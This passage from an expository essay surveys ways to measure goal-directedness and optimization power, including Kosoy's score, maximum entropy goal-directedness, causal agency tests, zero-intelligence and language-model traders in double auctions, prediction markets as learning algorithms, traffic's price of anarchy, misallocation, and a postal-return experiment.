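where C(U) is the complexity of the goal and B is the cost of specifying the beliefs. Complexity includes both the length of a program and the computing it needs. The system's score is the highest g that any goal and beliefs can give it.

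Suppose the simplest policy that does as well as a hypothetical permit office takes 10,000 bits to specify, the office's goal takes 200 and its beliefs take 1,800. The office then scores 8,000. If the proposed goal is instead to follow the office's rule book to the letter, the goal has to include the rule book, so it also takes about 10,000 bits and the score is about zero at most.

For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, Kosoy's score is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, applied to policies instead of outcomes. In the baseline, each extra bit of complexity makes a policy half as likely.

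Kosoy has also worked on a version that ignores computing time. A commenter on Kosoy's *the learning theoretic agenda status 2023* objected that this version could give a low score to a very capable optimizer, because a short program can run an enormous search. Kosoy agreed and called it a toy model. Even the version that includes computing time can't be calculated for a ministry, because nobody could find the simplest policy that does as well. It still explains why a short goal is good evidence when it accounts for a lot of complicated behaviour.

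### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts behaviour than chance does. They illustrate it with a mouse that can smell whether some cheese is to its left or right.

The investigator starts with a causal model, which shows what affects what. The cheese's position S affects the mouse's move D, and both affect whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. The investigator then picks a variable that might be a decision, here D, and a target the decision might be aimed at, T. The hypothesis to test is a utility function on the target, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

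The next step is to work out how something with this goal would behave. A perfect optimizer would always go towards the cheese, but real mice make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues use softened versions of the best policy. The probability of a move d is

$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d, s]}}{\sum_{d'} e^{\beta\, E[U \mid d', s]}}$$

where β says how reliably the mouse picks the better move. At zero it moves at random, and as β grows it makes fewer and fewer mistakes. Of all the policies that are equally successful on average, this one is the most random (it has the maximum entropy), so it assumes as little as possible beyond that level of success.

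Finally, the investigator finds the β that predicts the mouse's behaviour best and subtracts the score for guessing. With n possible moves,

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \max_\beta \; E\!\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \frac{1}{n}\right]$$

Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, which predicts exactly that percentage. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or about −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The mouse therefore scores 0.19 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.28 bits. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69 nats, or exactly one bit.

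Multiplying all the utilities by two doesn't change the score, because the best β halves. A system scores zero for any goal that it can't affect. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time gets the same 0.28 bits as one that runs toward it 80% of the time, since β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving such cases a minus sign would fix this. An investigator who leaves the sign out should check separately whether an office is steering toward the goal or away from it.

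### From one mouse to an office

MEG can cover many decisions at once, even when different people make them. Suppose a permit office decides 1,000 separate applications. Its goal might be to allow safe buildings and prevent unsafe ones, and it gets each case right with probability 0.8. If all mistakes are equally bad, each case adds 0.278 bits, for a total of 278 bits.

Like optimization power, the total grows with the number of cases, because each case adds evidence. An office that is right 60% of the time scores only 0.029 bits per case, but over 10,000 cases it scores 290 bits, almost three times the total of an office that decided 100 cases and got them all right. The maximum score per case rises with the number of options. It is one bit if the office can only approve or refuse, and two bits if it can also ask for more information or refer the case elsewhere. Comparisons between offices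 should therefore include both the score per case and the maximum.

The score also depends on which cases the office gets wrong. Suppose half of the cases are ten times as important as the others, and the office is still right 80% of the time on both kinds. Its score falls from 0.28 to 0.17 bits per case, because an office with this goal should make fewer mistakes on the important cases than on the others.

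If the investigator doesn't know the goal, the measure is the highest score across a class of utility functions. The choice of target then matters a lot, because if goals can refer to the system's own actions, every system that follows a fixed rule gets the maximum score. So there is little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes. Buildings may not be a much better target for the permit office, because if every permit leads to a building, a list of buildings is almost the same as a list of permits. The number of accidents would be a safer choice.

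A target can also be too far away to observe. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if decisions affect a distant target only through some intermediate variables, the system is at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the target. For example, a ministry that steers pensions in thirty years' time entirely through this year's savings rate must also appear goal-directed towards the savings rate. The investigator therefore doesn't have to wait thirty years to find evidence of a goal, though the savings rate may be only a means to an end.

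### The gridworld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row in between. Wind sometimes takes it one square further up than its chosen move would. The system gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for falling off the cliff, and loses 1 for every other square.

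In one experiment, a growing share of the moves was made random. With 10% random moves, the official goal scored 2.4 nats, and by 60% its score was close to zero. The best goal that a small neural network could find scored 26.1 nats at 10% and 1.0 at 60%. The gap between the two scores at 10% is surprisingly large. It may have the same cause as the permit office's lower score for careless work on important cases, since a system with the official goal would hardly ever make the mistake of stepping randomly next to a cliff.

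In the other experiment, the system behaved optimally, but they made the goal easier by adding more squares that counted as success.

| Squares in the goal | Official goal (nats) | Best goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the official goal mostly fell as the goal got easier, because success is weaker evidence that the system was pursuing the goal when many policies would succeed. The score for the best goal found stayed high because the system always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares predicted this better than the official goal did. The same could happen with a ministry that has a broad mission but in practice always pursues the easiest part of it.

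In the first row, the search found a goal that scored lower than the official one, but a perfect search should have done about as well or better. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm can get stuck and gives only a lower bound. A low score from such a search is therefore weak evidence that there is no goal.

### Changing what actions do

Prediction alone may not distinguish the plumber from the rock, because both keep the pipe blocked. But if the pipe gets wider, only the plumber fetches a bigger plug. Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A firm would pass this test if it set a different price after learning that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. *Agency from a causal perspective* gives the example of a man watering his lawn, who would adjust the sprinkler if the grass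 were a type that needed less water.

In their example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right, and slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse chooses right. If the ice changes so that the mouse slips more than half the time, left becomes the best choice, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will switch. The experimenter can also distinguish the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, it stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it valued its position only as a way to get cheese.

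Suppose overtime has always brought the permit office's wait back to 30 days after a busy period. Then a new computer system makes every file queue for an automatic check, and overtime no longer helps. An office aiming for 30 days will try something else, such as submitting the files earlier. An office that orders overtime whenever the backlog passes 500 files will keep ordering it. The two offices could have had identical records before the new system arrived.

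A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the device on in a cold room if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together pass. Likewise, an office that follows a fixed rule may fail by itself but pass if the system is defined to include the legislature that rewrites the rule.

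The test can find a goal that none of the members has. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common AI design made of an actor and a critic. The critic only predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor only chooses the action that the critic rates highest. A model that includes the critic's ratings shows two agents, neither of which is simply seeking reward. A coarser model without the ratings shows a single agent that tries to influence both the world and the reward. A third model, which treats only the critic as an agent, wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. Similarly, the town could have an inspector who only wants to make accurate forecasts and an official who always follows them. Together they would steer the town towards safe buildings, though an investigator who interviewed them separately might conclude that neither was trying to.

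The test can also merge separate agents. If a person and a robot share a goal, the algorithm assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error and hope to correct it. Until they do, one agent in the results may represent several officials who want the same thing.

MacDermott and colleagues object that this test gives only a yes or no, and they show that the answer can depend on how the investigator draws the model. Their mouse is in essentially the same situation as the one on ice, but the algorithm finds an agent only if the investigator has labelled some variables as mechanisms, meaning variables that determine how others behave. MEG doesn't require these labels and gives a number. But the number holds only for the conditions in which the investigator collected the data, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if an early difference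 leads them into different situations. They suggest also calculating MEG under changed conditions, which would combine the strengths of both methods.

### What a market or a ministry would have to provide

| Method | What the investigator needs | What the investigator has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or device | A record of inputs and actions | Possible goals and rules, and a penalty for complexity |
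| MEG | Decisions, what the deciders knew, and what other decisions would have led to | Decisions, targets and possible goals |
| Adaptation test | A way to change what actions do, and time for the system to notice | Variables, and which of them are mechanisms |

MEG requires a way to try out different policies and see what happens, but not a complete causal model. MacDermott and colleagues say that records alone aren't enough. For example, a ministry's files show what happened after each refusal, but not what would have happened if the ministry had approved the application. Some offices assign applications to caseworkers at random. If some caseworkers are stricter than others, similar applicants get different decisions, which provides part of the missing information.

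A market is harder to study in this way because traders keep much of what they know to themselves and react to one another. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, add a second mouse to the example to show why such reactions are a problem. If both mice choose simultaneously and each one's best move depends on the other's, the causal model contains a loop and the usual calculation no longer works. Game theory can handle such loops, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Even if each of 40 traders only chooses whether to sell today or tomorrow, there are about a trillion combinations.

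An investigator can avoid this by treating the whole market as one decision-maker, with total sales as the decision and the price or the food supply as the target. This makes the calculation easy, but the investigator has then assumed that the market acts as a unit, which is part of what they wanted to find out. A good score would show that the market's total behaviour is predictable in this way, but not that the market has preferences of its own.

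The adaptation test needs interventions that people notice. Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents if the experimenter can change how any variable responds to its causes and every agent then plays its best response. No experimenter has that much control over a national market. A new tax or a closed road changes a few relationships at once, and while the investigator waits for traders to learn about it, the weather, incomes and other rules may change too. A ministry is easier to test than a market because it can try a new procedure in some of its offices and keep the old one in others.

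### Whose goal is it?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. One of their reasons is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A permit office that decides everything within 30 days may want to be prompt, or it may want to avoid the complaints people can make on day 31. An experiment could separate some of these goals, for example by moving the date for complaints, but finer distinctions will always remain untested.

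Some of the paper's other examples are weaker. In one, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so the best behaviour for a mouse that wants to end up there looks the same as random behaviour. MEG gives this mouse a score of zero if both moves are equally good. That is reasonable if we read the score as an amount of evidence, because the mouse's behaviour gives no evidence either way.

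Abel and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agency in general. They argue that whether something is an agent depends on four choices: where its boundary lies, what counts as the source of its actions, which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Different choices may give different answers for the same thermostat. They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later. Kenton and colleagues accept the point for their own method, which can classify the same variable as a decision or as part of the background depending on what else is in the model.

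Some researchers propose looking inside the system instead, but this may not avoid the problem. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular and risks mistaking imitation for agency, so we should study the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, begin to do this by examining the internals of AI systems. But when Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, they couldn't train a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned, though they acknowledge that a different classifier might have succeeded. They explain the result by arguing that very different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. This is even more likely in ministries,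 where one may rely on written rules and another on a few experienced people.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) responds to the worry about observers by arguing that a measure like MEG makes the interpretation explicit, because it always gives the score relative to stated candidate goals. If two investigators disagree about a market, they can find out why by comparing their targets and lists of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures if people state the assumptions prominently and apply the methods only where they fit.

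Some stated choices are better than others. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power could help to decide between them, and investigators can check it on cases they haven't used yet. The check is especially important if they have tried many goals. Suppose an office decides every application by tossing a coin, and an investigator tests 1,000 unrelated goals against its files. The best of them will typically score about 8 bits by luck. If the investigator picks the goal using half of the files and scores it on the other half, those 8 bits disappear.

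## Measuring a market

Scoring a market the same way as the umbrella auction requires knowing what each item is worth to everyone who might own it, which real traders seldom reveal. Economists can instead build a small market and assign the values themselves, or estimate how far a large system falls short of a calculated optimum. Either method gives a number that can stand in for optimization power, but the number depends on how outcomes are ranked and what the system is compared with.

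### Markets with assigned values

The economist Vernon Smith made the first approach famous. His *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962) reported a series of trading games that tested the theory of competitive markets. In one, described in a survey by Duffy, 11 buyers and 11 sellers traded single units of the same good. Smith privately gave each buyer a value for the unit and each seller a cost. The values and the costs both ranged from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. A buyer's profit was the value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus the cost. The participants traded in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asks, and anyone can accept the best offer from the other side.

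To find the highest possible total profit, we pair the buyer with the highest value with the seller with the lowest cost, then the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. The first five pairs gain $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00 and $0.50. The sixth pair gains nothing, because both are at $2, and any further pair would lose money. The group can therefore earn at most $7.50 per round. Allocative efficiency is the share of this maximum that it does earn:

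$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\sum_{\text{trades}} (\text{value} - \text{cost})}{7.50}$$

Prices don't appear in the formula because they only move money from one trader to another.

Efficiency ranks outcomes by total profit, counting each dollar equally no matter who gets it. A market where nobody trades scores 0%, so the implied comparison is with having no market. Efficiency can't show who received the gains or whether prices settled. It also can't show that the market met anyone's needs, since the experimenter made up the values.

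In theory, the price in this market should be $2. Smith's traders didn't know that price or one another's values. In the first round they made five trades, all below $2. In the fifth they made six, at an average price of $2.03. Between those rounds, the typical distance between a price and $2 fell from 12% to 3.5%.

### Traders who bid at random

Many people blamed the 1987 stock market crash on program trading, so Shyam Sunder taught a course on it. In *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, Sunder (2022) recalls that his students wrote trading programs and wanted one of his to compete against. He and Dan Gode supplied programs whose strategy was one line of code. A seller asked for a random price between the unit's cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and the unit's value. The programs had no memory and didn't try to maximize anything, but they never offered to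 trade at a loss.

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) compared markets of these programs with markets of people. They also tried programs that ignored values and costs. Duffy gives the averages.

| Traders | Allocative efficiency |
|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78.3% |
| Random, no losses | 98.7% |
| People | 97.6% |

Sunder and Gode spent months looking for a bug that would explain the result. They found many bugs, but fixing them made no difference.

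Gode and Sunder's experiment is a swap test on a whole market. They replaced every person with a random number generator, and efficiency remained almost unchanged. They concluded that the efficiency comes largely from the structure of the auction.

A simplified market shows how rules can do this. Suppose one buyer values a single unit at £1, and a large crowd of other buyers values it at some smaller amount β. If the seller gives the unit to somebody at random, a member of the crowd will almost certainly get it, and efficiency is close to zero when β is small. Now suppose that bidders have to honour their bids and the highest bid wins. When everyone bids at random, the best bid from a large crowd will be very close to β. The £1 buyer bids less than that with probability β, and each time this happens the market wastes 1 − β. The expected waste is

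$$\beta(1-\beta) \le \tfrac{1}{4}$$

so efficiency is at least 75%. The rules work because the buyers who are most likely to win by mistake are those whose winning does the least harm. According to Sunder, letting sellers post asks as well raises the lower bound to 81%.

The share of possible gains that traders realize also depends on the number of rounds of offers. If a single buyer with a value of £1 meets a single seller with a cost of zero, a random bid will be at least as high as a random ask half the time. One round therefore realizes 50% of the gains on average, but the two will eventually trade if the rounds continue.

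### Do the rules or the traders do the optimizing?

Avoiding losses accounts for 20 percentage points of efficiency in the table, but it isn't obvious whether to credit the rules or the traders. Sunder regards avoiding losses as almost the same as a budget limit that the market imposes. Duffy notes that it requires traders to know their own values exactly, and that people in auction experiments sometimes bid more than their values. A laboratory exchange could reject such bids, because the experimenter assigned the values. A vegetable market can't, so its traders have to do this part of the optimization themselves.

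LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari found in *Allocative efficiency and traders' protection under zero intelligence behavior* (2008) that the result also depended on a rule other researchers had overlooked. In Gode and Sunder's market, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and asks, so the traders had to draw new ones. With this rule, 200 random traders averaged 91% efficiency over 500 runs. Without it, each trader made only one offer and average efficiency was 50%. The worst run with the rule was better than the best run without it. Cancelling only some of the offers worked about as well as cancelling them all, but high efficiency required some new offers. Part of the auction's apparent intelligence therefore comes from letting traders make many random offers.

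In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Cliff and Bruten challenged the claim that random traders find the equilibrium price. They showed that when supply and demand are asymmetric, average prices can be far from equilibrium, and that the gap is predictable before trading starts. Suppose ten sellers have costs of £50 each and five buyers have values between £60 and £100. The equilibrium price is £50 because sellers outnumber buyers. Random sellers never ask for less than £50 and nearly always ask for more, so the average price stays above £50 however long the market runs. But efficiency is 100% once all five buyers have bought, because every seller has the same cost.

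The example suggests that their objection applies more to prices than to efficiency. Cliff and Bruten also designed traders that bid partly at random but use a simple form of machine learning. These traders' results were significantly closer to those of humans, so Cliff and Bruten concluded that finding the equilibrium price takes a little intelligence.

Traders' abilities matter more in harder markets. Duffy describes an experiment by Mark Van Boening and Nathaniel Wilcox in which sellers paid a large cost only if they decided to trade, so each seller's profit depended on how many others entered. People did much worse than in an ordinary double auction, and random traders did significantly worse than people. In another experiment, Paul Brewer and colleagues replaced each unit as soon as someone traded it, and random traders' prices did not tend to converge. Prices had converged in the original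 design because the units with the largest possible gains usually traded first, which left a narrower range of possible prices for the rest.

The rules of a simple double auction can allocate goods almost entirely on their own, as long as traders avoid losses and get enough attempts to trade. This doesn't mean that the rules would do the same in another market, or that they would lead to the right price.

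### Replacing the traders with language models

Two studies from 2026 vary the traders and the rules in similar markets. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues repeated Smith's experiment with three language models in place of people. They ran the five-round experiment ten times with each model. The table gives the lowest and highest average efficiency in any round, and the typical distance of prices from $2 in the last round.

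| Traders | Efficiency | Price deviation in round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36–67% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58–83% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79–91% | 11.7% |
| People in 1962 | Not reported | 3.5% |

The smallest model did best. GPT-5.4 usually improved on the previous offer by a single cent and waited until bids and asks had almost met, so many rounds ended before profitable trades were made. A random trader doesn't have this problem because its offers vary widely. Struski and colleagues acknowledge that longer rounds might have allowed more trades but regard slow convergence as a failure in itself. They caution that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

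In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) changed the trading rules while keeping buyers' values and sellers' costs the same. Four buyers had values of 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four sellers had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85, so the highest possible total gain from trade was 120. In a call market, everyone submits a sealed offer and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks. In the two posted-price markets, one side names prices and the other accepts or declines. In bilateral bargaining, each trader makes one offer to a randomly chosen partner.

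| Rules | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 88.6% |
| Continuous double auction | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% | 71.5% |
| Sellers post prices | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Buyers post prices | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Bilateral bargaining | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% | 56.4% |

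The rules account for about 32% of the variation among the 20 individual results, and the choice of model accounts for 22%. The other 46% comes from how particular models do under particular rules, though some of this is chance, because each result averages only ten markets. Gemini, for example, was perfect in the call market but the worst of the four models in the double auction. For these traders, there is no general answer to whether the rules or the traders do the optimizing.

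The call market's high score also needs careful interpretation. Its matching program sorts the offers and selects the trades, so it is closer to a central agent than anything in the other four markets.

Bilateral bargaining had the lowest average efficiency, but its prices were closest to equilibrium. The example with ten identical sellers showed the reverse, a correct allocation at the wrong price. An investigator therefore can't infer from prices alone how well a market allocates goods.

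As with the umbrellas, a lottery can capture some of the gains. Dealing out the four units at random among the eight traders would realize 35% of the possible gains on average, about what Gemini's double auctions achieved. In Smith's market, the same kind of lottery would realize none of the gains on average, so an efficiency of 35% would be an achievement there.

Language models sometimes trade at least as efficiently as people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) tested them in asset markets, where people often create bubbles and crashes. The models usually kept prices near the asset's fundamental value. This measure ranks outcomes by how close the price is to the fundamental value, which the experimenter knows but researchers studying real stock markets don't.

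### Prediction markets as learning algorithms

A prediction market sells shares that pay £1 if a particular outcome happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the outcome has more than a 60% chance should be willing to pay 60p for a share, so the price can serve as the group's forecast. In some of these markets, people trade with an automated market maker, which is a program that sets prices by a formula. One common formula, Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, sets the price of outcome i at

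$$p_i = \frac{e^{q_i/b}}{\sum_j e^{q_j/b}}$$

where qᵢ is the number of shares in that outcome that traders hold, and b controls how many shares it takes to move the price.

Suppose b is 100 and there are two horses, so both prices start at 50p. A trader who buys 110 shares in the first horse pays about £69 and raises its price to 75p. If the horse wins, she makes about £41; otherwise she loses her £69. In general, a trader who moves the price of the winning outcome from p to p′ earns b log(p′/p).

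However many people trade, the market maker pays them a total of b log(final price/starting price), where the prices are those of the outcome that happens. In this example, that is £69 for each doubling of the price, or £69 per bit. Each trader's profit measures how many bits they added to the forecast or removed from it. But if two people have the same tip, the first to trade gets all the credit.

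The ordering ranks forecasts by how much probability they gave to what happened, and the baseline is the starting price. The resulting bits measure how much the forecast improved, whereas Yudkowsky's measure would give how unlikely such a good forecast was.

Chen and Vaughan (2010), in *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, proved that a market maker like this is mathematically equivalent to a learning algorithm. The algorithm takes advice from N experts and gives each one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. In every round, each expert suffers a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm suffers the weighted average of these losses. If L is a total loss over T rounds, the algorithm's regret is

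$$L_{\text{algorithm}} - \min_i L_i$$

Regret here is relative to the single expert who turned out best, not the best possible result. An algorithm has "no regret" if its average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

An algorithm that always follows the expert with the best record so far can do badly. If two experts take turns being right, it may switch to each one just before that expert's next mistake, and lose about twice as much as either of them. The Weighted Majority algorithm avoids this by gradually changing the weight it gives each expert. That weight is proportional to e^(−ηL), where L is the expert's total loss so far and η is the learning rate.

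This has the same form as the market maker's price formula. Outcomes correspond to experts, prices to weights, and trades to losses. When an expert incurs a loss, the algorithm acts as if someone had sold shares in that expert. Chen and Vaughan warn in *Connections Between Markets and Learning* that identifying the experts with the traders is natural but wrong.

The proof uses the fact that the market maker can't lose more than some fixed amount B. Suppose each unit of an expert's loss corresponds to selling ε shares. If prices stayed still during a trade, the market maker's loss would be exactly ε times the algorithm's regret. But prices do move, and this changes the amount by at most ε²φ/2 per round, where φ limits how fast prices respond to trades. Therefore

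$$\varepsilon \times \text{regret} \le B + \frac{\varepsilon^2 \varphi T}{2}$$

Dividing by ε and choosing its best value gives

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{2B\varphi T}$$

For the logarithmic rule, B is b log N and φ is 2/b, so the bound becomes 2√(T log N) for any b. With ten experts, regret is at most 304 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 per round, and at most 0.003 per round over a million rounds. Chen and Vaughan extend the correspondence to a family of market makers. For example, one with a quadratic scoring rule matches online gradient descent, a standard machine learning method.

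This measure fits a market more cleanly than any other formal measure because the rules define exactly what the system is, what counts as a loss and what to compare it with. The bound holds for every possible sequence of trades, so the investigator doesn't need to know what the traders believe or want.

For the same reason, the bound can't show that the traders know anything. If they all buy shares in a horse that will lose, its price rises, and the algorithm has correctly learned from misleading data. Evidence that prices are accurate has to come from elsewhere. Chen and Vaughan mention that election markets can beat polls and companies' internal markets can beat professional sales forecasts.

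The result also covers only some markets. Zang and Andrade point out in *Prediction Markets are Learning Algorithms* that it excludes markets based on order books, in which traders' own offers set the prices. Smith's double auctions and most stock exchanges work this way. Where the result does apply, a pricing formula that somebody designed does the learning, so the traders aren't solely responsible for what the market learns.

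### Traffic and the price of anarchy

Road traffic is a distributed system, though not a market, and researchers can calculate its best outcome. Its price of anarchy is the total travel time when all drivers take the fastest route for themselves, divided by the lowest possible total.

Suppose thousands of drivers can use either of two roads. The long road always takes 60 minutes. The short road takes 60 minutes if everyone uses it, 30 minutes if half do, and so on in proportion. The short road is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. If half of the drivers took each road, the average would be 45 minutes. The price of anarchy is therefore 60/45, or 1.33. A toll on the short road worth 30 minutes of drivers' time would produce the better split, so the inefficiency in this case comes from not charging drivers to use that road.

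In *Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2008), Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong simulated traffic in Boston, New York and London. They found that selfish route choices could make travel take up to about 30% longer than necessary. They also found that closing certain streets would speed up traffic, because a shortcut can lead drivers to slow one another down. A later study by Barnabé Monnot, Francisco Benita and Georgios Piliouras followed the journeys of thousands of students in Singapore and estimated a price of anarchy between 1.11 and 1.22. These real journeys don't have to match the perfectly selfish choices in a simulation.

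The ordering ranks outcomes by total travel time, so a minute counts the same for an ambulance as for a shopper. Comparing the outcome only with the best possible routing can't show whether the drivers' choices achieve anything. In the two-road example, drivers who chose by tossing a coin would split almost evenly and get very close to the optimum, while drivers who all choose the fastest route get the worst possible average time.

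### Misallocation across firms

For a whole economy, nobody can assign the values or calculate the best outcome exactly. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2009), Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow used factory records to estimate how far output fell short of the best outcome. Suppose an extra hour of work brings in £30 at one bakery and £10 at another. Moving an hour from the second to the first would raise the value of output by £20. In their model, these returns would be equal across all firms in an industry if the market were efficient, so large differences suggest labour and capital are in the wrong places.

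Hsieh and Klenow estimated that reducing differences between plants in the marginal products of labour and capital to the level in the United States would raise manufacturing productivity by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. They compared allocations by their output from the same total labour and capital, and their benchmark, the United States, has inefficiencies of its own.

Mistakes in the records look just like misallocation. If the first bakery overstated its revenue, its workers would seem more productive than they are, and moving more people there might achieve nothing. In *Misallocation or Mismeasurement?*, Mark Bils, Klenow and Cian Ruane looked for such mistakes by following factories over time. When a factory's revenue per worker is overstated, its recorded revenue rises less than it should as the factory grows. Their correction lowered the estimated potential gains from reallocation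 by 20% in India and by 60% in the United States.

The correction was larger for the United States, so it doesn't necessarily bring India closer to the American standard. Even with perfect records, the estimate wouldn't show how much of the remaining gap is due to markets, because it doesn't distinguish between the reasons a firm may have too few workers. Its owner may be unable to borrow, a law may limit its size, or it may still be growing.

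### Which scores convert into bits?

Efficiency is easiest to convert into bits in laboratory auctions, because the investigator can list every allocation. Smith's market has 22 people and 11 units, so there are 705,432 ways to choose who gets one. If a lottery makes these equally likely, the conversion is as follows.

| Allocative efficiency | Score against a lottery |
|---|---|
| 100% | 18.4 bits |
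| 97% | 16.8 bits |
| 90% | 14.0 bits |
| 50% | About 5 bits |
| 0% (no trade) | 0.9 bits |

Near the optimum, a small loss of efficiency removes many bits, as with the umbrellas, so the conversion has to use each round's allocation rather than the average efficiency. Struski and colleagues have released experimental data that would make this possible.

The choice of baseline matters here too. Measured against random traders in the same auction, the people in Gode and Sunder's experiment would probably score about one bit or less, because the random traders did slightly better on average than the people did.

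Dividing the logarithmic market maker's payments by b log 2 converts them to bits. Regret isn't measured in bits, because it compares total losses and doesn't involve the probability of doing well.

The price of anarchy is a more useful measure of traffic than a score in bits. Researchers could convert traffic results into bits by simulating drivers who choose their routes at random, but this would hide most of what matters. In the two-road example, thousands of drivers choosing by coin toss would almost never average as much as 46 minutes. Averages of 46 and 60 minutes would therefore both score practically zero bits, despite the 14-minute difference.

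Factory records alone are not enough to convert misallocation estimates into a measure of optimization power. The records show only how workers and machines were actually arranged, so they provide no baseline.

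## Measuring a bureaucracy

Nobody pays a market price for a building permit, and an applicant who dislikes the service can't take the application to a rival office. An investigator studying a government agency therefore lacks the prices and assigned values that made it possible to score a market. Agencies also have several goals. A tax office should collect what people owe, treat similar taxpayers alike and keep its own costs down, but there is no agreed rate for trading one goal against another.

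A performance target supplies an ordering of outcomes, but a statistic tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In England, the government wanted ambulances to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described records in which arrivals clustered just below eight minutes, and reported evidence that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their times. Optimization power calculated from those records would partly measure how well the services edited them.

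Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing a narrow task with an undisputed goal, and by collecting evidence that officials can't easily influence.

### Letters to streets that don't exist

In *Letter Grading Government Efficiency* (2014), Chong, La Porta and colleagues tested whether postal services return undeliverable letters. Between December 2010 and February 2011, they posted ten letters from Massachusetts to each of 159 countries, two to each of its five largest cities. Each address had a real city and postcode but an invented business and street. They named the streets after Nobel laureates in economics and famous composers. A real street would have spoiled the test, because a postman might have delivered the letter to whoever lived there.

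All of these countries have agreed to postal rules that require them to return such letters within a month, at the expense of the sender's country. The rules fix the goal, so Chong and colleagues didn't have to choose one. Postal workers couldn't ask the distant sender for a bribe, and they had no reason to suspect anyone was grading them, so they couldn't game the result.

About 59% of the letters came back within roughly a year, and 35% within 90 days. Twenty-one countries, including Norway, Uruguay and Algeria, returned all ten of their letters, while 16 countries, including Russia and Cambodia, returned none. High-income countries returned 85% of their letters and low-income countries 32%.

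Chong and colleagues argue that returning foreigners' letters need not keep a poor country's postal workers from better uses, because the sender's country covers the cost. They also found that countries with more accountable and less corrupt governments returned more letters, even after allowing for income. A more serious limitation is the small sample of ten letters. A service that returns 59% of all such letters could easily return four or eight out of ten by chance.

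The study also gives some evidence about what makes a postal service effective. If a country's postcode database includes street names, a sorting machine can detect a false address immediately; otherwise, a person has to notice it. Chong and colleagues estimated output per worker by combining the return rate with the volume of mail per employee. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the database was associated with about 155% more output per worker. A similar improvement in an index of professional administration, roughly the difference between India and Japan, was associated with 108% more. These are correlations between countries, but they suggest that some of the optimizing happens in a database and some depends on how the state hires and manages its officials.

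### The letters as a score in bits

The letter test is easy to convert into Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose that under the baseline each letter independently has a 59% chance of coming back, the world average. The chance of getting all ten back is then 0.59¹⁰, or about 1 in 186 using the unrounded average, so returning all ten counts as 7.5 bits of optimization. If the goal is to return letters within 90 days, the baseline probability for each letter is 35%.

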